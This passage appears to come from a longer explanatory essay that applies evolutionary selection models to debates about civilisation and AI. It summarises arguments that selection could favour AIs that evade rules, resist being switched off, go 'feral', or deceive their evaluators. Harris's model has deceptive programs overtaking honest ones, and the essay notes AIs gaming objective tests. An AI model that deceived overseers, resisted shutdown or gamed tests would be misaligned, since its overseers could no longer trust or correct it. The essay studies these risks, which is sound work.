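| Two lineages that coexist for tens of thousands of generations | 9 |
| Defects in DNA repair | 6 |
| Growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen | 1 |

Each population also has its own set of mutations. Exact mutations repeat least because there are usually many ways to produce the same improvement. Suppose a change in any of ten genes would help, and each gene has 50 equally likely mutations that produce the same benefit. Two populations that both improve will then have changed the same gene 10% of the time and have the same mutation only 0.2% of the time. Exact repeats are more common where few mutations work. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo,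 2015) reports that similar traits in different animals, plants and yeasts have often evolved through independent mutations in the same genes.

A rare innovation is hard to repeat if it needs several mutations and brings no benefit until the last one arrives. Selection for the new ability can't favor the earlier mutations, so a population must get them by luck or as by-products of other adaptations.

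Even a very repeatable result, such as higher fitness, may hold only in the environment where the populations evolved. Blount and colleagues note that populations with similar fitness there often differ more in other environments. For example, twelve populations that evolved similar fitness on glucose may differ in fitness on another sugar.

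## Apply the checks to claims about civilisation and AI

There is only one human civilisation to observe, and nobody can restart it from frozen samples. Arguments about where it must end up therefore depend heavily on their assumptions, as do arguments about AI systems that copy or redesign themselves.

### Does competition strip away everything else?

Alexander's argument in *Meditations on Moloch* is easiest to defend when the sacrifices are small. Suppose communities that support musicians grow 1% a year more slowly than those that don't. By the arithmetic of the takeover example, communities without musicians would go from 0.1% of the total to 99.9% in about 1,390 years, even if everyone loved music. The same reasoning applies to leisure, care for the old and anything else a community could give up to grow faster.

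This assumes that communities cannot agree to keep their musicians, that losing them has no hidden disadvantage, and that nothing else disturbs the competition. Mowshowitz disputes that real competition is this intense. *Perfect Competition* describes the idealised case, in which many sellers offer identical products to fully informed buyers, and firms enter and leave freely. The price then falls to the cost of making one more unit, which leaves producers nothing to spend on other values.

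The survival of music and leisure is weak evidence against Alexander, because a slow takeover also leaves most things in place for a long time. Mowshowitz has a better argument, which is that people under extreme pressure stop raising children and maintaining infrastructure, so the next crisis may destroy the system that put them under that pressure.

Suppose lean communities grow 1% a year faster than communities that keep reserves, but a crisis halves the lean ones and reduces the others by only a tenth. If crises come every 50 years, each cycle multiplies the ratio of lean communities to the others by 1.01^50 × 0.5/0.9, or 0.91, so the lean ones disappear. If crises come every 100 years, the factor is 1.50 and the lean ones take over. The ratio stays constant if crises come about every 59 years. Mowshowitz concedes that shocks may stop in a more static and technologically advanced future,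 which would make the danger much greater.

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Alexander's essay does not clearly separate two problems. The first arises in an arms race where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an enforceable agreement would help both. The second arises when a rival values the race itself, so no such agreement is possible. Carlsmith's example of such a rival is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one, and they would not regard this as a waste.

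The usual reply is the "strategy-stealing assumption", AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their ruthless rivals and use the resources they win to pursue their own aims. Carlsmith thinks this may well be false, because good agents may refuse to lie, may have to protect frail humans, or may lose time reflecting. They would also not want to burn the galaxies they hoped to use.

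Such a handicap matters more the longer the race lasts. If locusts start with half the territory and grow 1% faster per round than everyone else, they hold 62% of it after 50 rounds and 99% after about 462. If all the territory is taken by round 50 and is easy to defend, the other agents keep 38% of it.

Carlsmith also admits he picked locusts because they are the hardest case, and that real competition may never produce them. He doubts there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. Even a world of locusts might contain intelligence and perhaps consciousness, if these help them compete. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over such competitors, although that control could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

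### Could a civilisation choose its future?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming.

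Assadi takes one possible future from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and another from the economist Robin Hanson. In Bostrom's, digital minds compete for work and lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't make them more productive. In Hanson's, settlers spread through space, and those who use resources for anything except further settlement lose out to those who don't.

People today can make many choices that do not help them compete, but Assadi gives reasons why this may not last. Technology now changes too quickly for the best practices of one period to take over before the next begins. If progress slowed, selection would have more time to work. Income per person would also stop rising if a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, and population growth might then push people back to subsistence.

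He identifies three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could agree to ban them and enforce the agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on the remote Andaman Islands once did.

Each of these is uncertain. For example, rivals might build software together to enforce a treaty, but one of them could sabotage it. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write a nuclear warhead inspection program that cheated but looked honest to expert judges. The winning program accepted objects that contained very little nuclear material.

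Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

With illustrative probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, the bound is 21%. Someone who thinks each way out has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones fail gets a bound of 0.8%. That confidence is hard to justify because whatever prevents a world government may also prevent strong agreements.

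The bound holds only for someone who believes that an evolutionary future is unavoidable without all three. It also covers every unchosen future, including pleasant ones, so it does not give the probability of Bostrom's or Hanson's scenario. A way out also has to last, and a world government with a 1% chance of collapse per century has only a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Assadi suggests that advanced AI could make institutions more durable, because people could store the AI's goals with error correction and reset it if those goals drifted.

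### Would selection make AIs selfish?

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will tend to favour selfish AIs. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. He argues that companies and armies will run many kinds of AI agent, copy those that work and drop the rest, so all three conditions will hold.

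An agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught, so the less scrupulous agent will often do more for its owner. An agent that is hard to switch off will also tend to last longer. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He thinks careful developers alone cannot prevent this, because others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete theirs.

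In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting, and therefore don't determine which traits spread. Dog breeders have long killed aggressive animals or refused to breed from them, which has made many breeds meek. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they consider AI domesticated so far because people decide which systems to develop and release. Domestication does not make AI safe, since an army could select for lethal systems just as some breeders breed fighting dogs.

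Hendrycks expects competition to take this choice away from developers. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines compete fiercely too, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish failures. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many uses and even its makers do not fully understand how it works. But people can direct selection without fully understanding what they are selecting, as breeders did with crops and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA.

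The comparison with airlines shows that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but it is less reassuring about faults that customers cannot see. Plane crashes are widely reported, while users of a deceptive AI may be satisfied with it because they have not noticed the deception.

Both sides agree that AIs would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and expect that after many generations of it, AIs would seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that intelligent AIs might instead plan their own evolution. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people will keep control of which AIs get copied. Harris notes that AIs already play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors, while people still decide which ones to run.

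### Could AI agents police one another?

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks what would happen if people lost that control but had written the agents' original principles. In his model, AI farmers grow barley or hops and must trade with a grower of the other crop to make beer. Each farmer sends some of the beer to humans and uses the rest to take over new farms. Farmers who share with humans therefore expand more slowly, and those willing to trade with anyone lose to selfish farmers.

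The sharers can defend themselves by refusing to trade. Suppose "enforcers" send half their beer to humans and trade only with other enforcers, while selfish farmers keep everything. If each successful trade gives both farmers one unit of beer, their average expansion is as follows:

| Share of enforcers | Enforcer's expansion | Selfish farmer's expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
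| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Enforcers win if they start above two thirds of the population and lose if they start below. The deer hunters faced the same kind of threshold. A population of enforcers can resist a few selfish mutants, so it is stable if it is infinite and mutants are rare. But enforcers must also refuse to trade with farmers who share but don't enforce. Otherwise those farmers would do equally well and could become common by chance, which would let selfish farmers in.

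Chassang finds that strict enforcement is not stochastically stable in a finite population with continuing mutation. Its basin of attraction is smaller than that of selfishness, so chance tips the population towards selfishness more easily than back again. He proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, who share and refuse trades only when they are a large enough majority, say more than 75%. Below that level they behave exactly like selfish farmers, so they lose no ground on average and may drift back above 75%, where they have the advantage. With a suitable threshold, pragmatic enforcement is stochastically stable, but humans receive nothing from these enforcers while they are below the threshold.

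Chassang also ran simulations in which language models made the farmers' decisions and revised their own principles after each round. Farmers who simply shared soon gave way to selfish ones. Sharing lasted longer with strict enforcers but eventually collapsed. Pragmatic enforcers sustained more sharing for longer than any alternative.

These results depend on farmers seeing one another's principles before they trade. If a selfish farmer could pass as an enforcer, it would trade with enforcers and still keep all its beer. The simulations also stop after a limited time, so they cannot confirm a prediction about the very long run.

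### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make the stronger claim that any AI able to maintain itself without people would eventually cause human extinction, whatever goals it started with. They call the mechanism "substrate-needs convergence". Such an AI would have to replace its worn-out parts, so it would consist of a changing population of hardware and code. Variants whose side effects helped produce more of the same parts would become more common, even if nobody had designed them to.

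Computer hardware tolerates conditions that would kill people, and making it requires extreme conditions, such as the roughly 1,400°C needed to melt silicon. Landry and Ellen conclude that selection would gradually change the planet to suit machines. They do not think a built-in safety system could prevent this, because the system could model and correct only a small part of the AI's effects on the world, while selection would act on all of them. Removing the harmful variants the system detected would also leave more room for those it missed.

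Critics have suggested that selection might be so weak, and advanced AI so good at correcting errors, that nothing noticeable would happen before the Sun destroys the Earth. Landry puts the time to extinction at less than 500 years. In support, Ellen points out that code copies almost instantly, machines can make parts in days or months, and new variants can reuse existing functions. These are reasons to expect faster change than in animals, but they do not establish a rate, and Ellen says that he cannot calculate the rates.

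He also extrapolates the growth in energy use and concludes that waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. This separate argument requires the growth to continue while the planet becomes uninhabitable.

Other critics argue that opposing pressures could be stronger. Most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for thousands of years, so a culture can restrain itself even when it has something to gain. Ellen answers that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, that cows need much the same environment as people, and that almost every part of the AI would have to show the same restraint.

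Engineers can also store many copies of a program and restore any copy that differs from the rest. Ellen accepts that this corrects simple copying errors. But an AI that keeps learning also keeps writing new code, which has no original to check it against. Critics suggest keeping a fixed controller and letting only the systems under it learn. Ellen replies that the controller would need another controller to correct its errors, and so on without end.

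Even if selection acts on more effects than any controller can track, the outcome depends on rates. Suppose a harmful variant has a 1% advantage per round and safety checks remove 2% of its copies each round. Its numbers relative to the rest change by a factor of 1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99 per round, so it dies out. If the checks remove only 0.5%, the factor is about 1.005, and the variant grows from 0.1% to 99.9% of the population in about 2,800 rounds.

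To show that extinction is inevitable, Landry and Ellen would have to prove that some harmful variant will always arise, pass on its effects, and spread faster than any possible system can remove it. Their argument gives reasons to worry that this will happen but doesn't prove that it must.

### When self-designing AIs reach the highest fitness

Harris's model of AIs that design their successors gives exact conditions for one kind of inevitability. The possible programs form an endless tree, with branches from each program to the successors it might design. A program's fitness is the computing power people give to its successors. Fitness doesn't have to rise. If every program designs one successor half as fit as itself, average fitness falls towards zero, because there is never anything better to select.

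A program's own fitness does not determine how well its descendants will do. Suppose a program designs equal numbers of two successors, X and Y. X has fitness 2, but all its descendants have fitness 1. Y has fitness 1, and all its descendants have fitness 1.01. X's line is soon twice as large as Y's, but Y's overtakes it after about 70 generations.

Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run. If *Z*(*s*) is the total number of descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*), when that limit exists. It equals 1 for X and 1.01 for Y. X's early doubling doesn't affect its exponent, because 2^(1/*s*) approaches 1 as *s* grows.

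In one of Harris's examples, each program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The first program has fitness 1, and the change in fitness starts at 1/2 and halves each time.

| Steps from the first program | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Up | 1.5 | 2 |
| Down | 0.5 | 1 |
| Up, up | 1.75 | 2 |
| Up, down | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Down, up | 0.75 | 1 |
| Down, down | 0.25 | 0.5 |

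Here each exponent is the highest fitness that the program's descendants can approach. After ten steps up, every later descendant has a fitness close to 2. Only one in 1,024 lines starts that way, but this early loss happens only once, so it doesn't affect long-run growth per generation.

A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, and any line whose exponent falls below the first program's shrinks towards zero as a share of the population. Descendants of the program one step up make up 50% of the population after one generation, 75% after two and 90% after three. Later, the lines within that group that step down also shrink towards zero.

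Harris's guarantee that fitness settles at its highest reachable value depends on "locked" copies, which can only copy themselves. Ordinary copying is not enough. Suppose the best program has fitness 1, and half its successors are exact copies while the other half are duds that never reproduce. The copies produce duds at the same rate, so average fitness stays at 0.5. If instead 1% of its successors are locked copies, 49% are ordinary copies and 50% are duds, the locked copies make up 92% of the population after ten generations and almost all of it eventually, because they produce no duds.

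This guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. New programs may be so much fitter than earlier ones that they keep outnumbering the locked copies, and many of their successors may be duds.

High fitness also isn't necessarily good for people. Harris considers evaluators who reward both real capability and success at deceiving them. If capability and deception evolve independently and their contributions to fitness add up, the conditions that guarantee the highest fitness also guarantee the most deception. Suppose capability contributes at most 10 to a program's fitness and deception at most 3. A program with the maximum of both has fitness 13, compared with 10 for an equally capable honest one. If both copy themselves faithfully, the deceptive program grows from 0.1% to 99.9% of their combined population in about 53 generations.

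In Harris's model, deception spreads without any hidden aims, because people reward what looks good to them. This weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies to Hendrycks, that an AI would hide selfish aims from its evaluators only if it already had such aims. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement, although AIs might still find ways to score well without doing the task properly.

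Boudry and Friederich also expect developers to notice deception and select against it. Harris's model leaves this out because its evaluators never change how they judge. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough, and took away more computing power than the programs gained by deceiving, selection would favour honesty.
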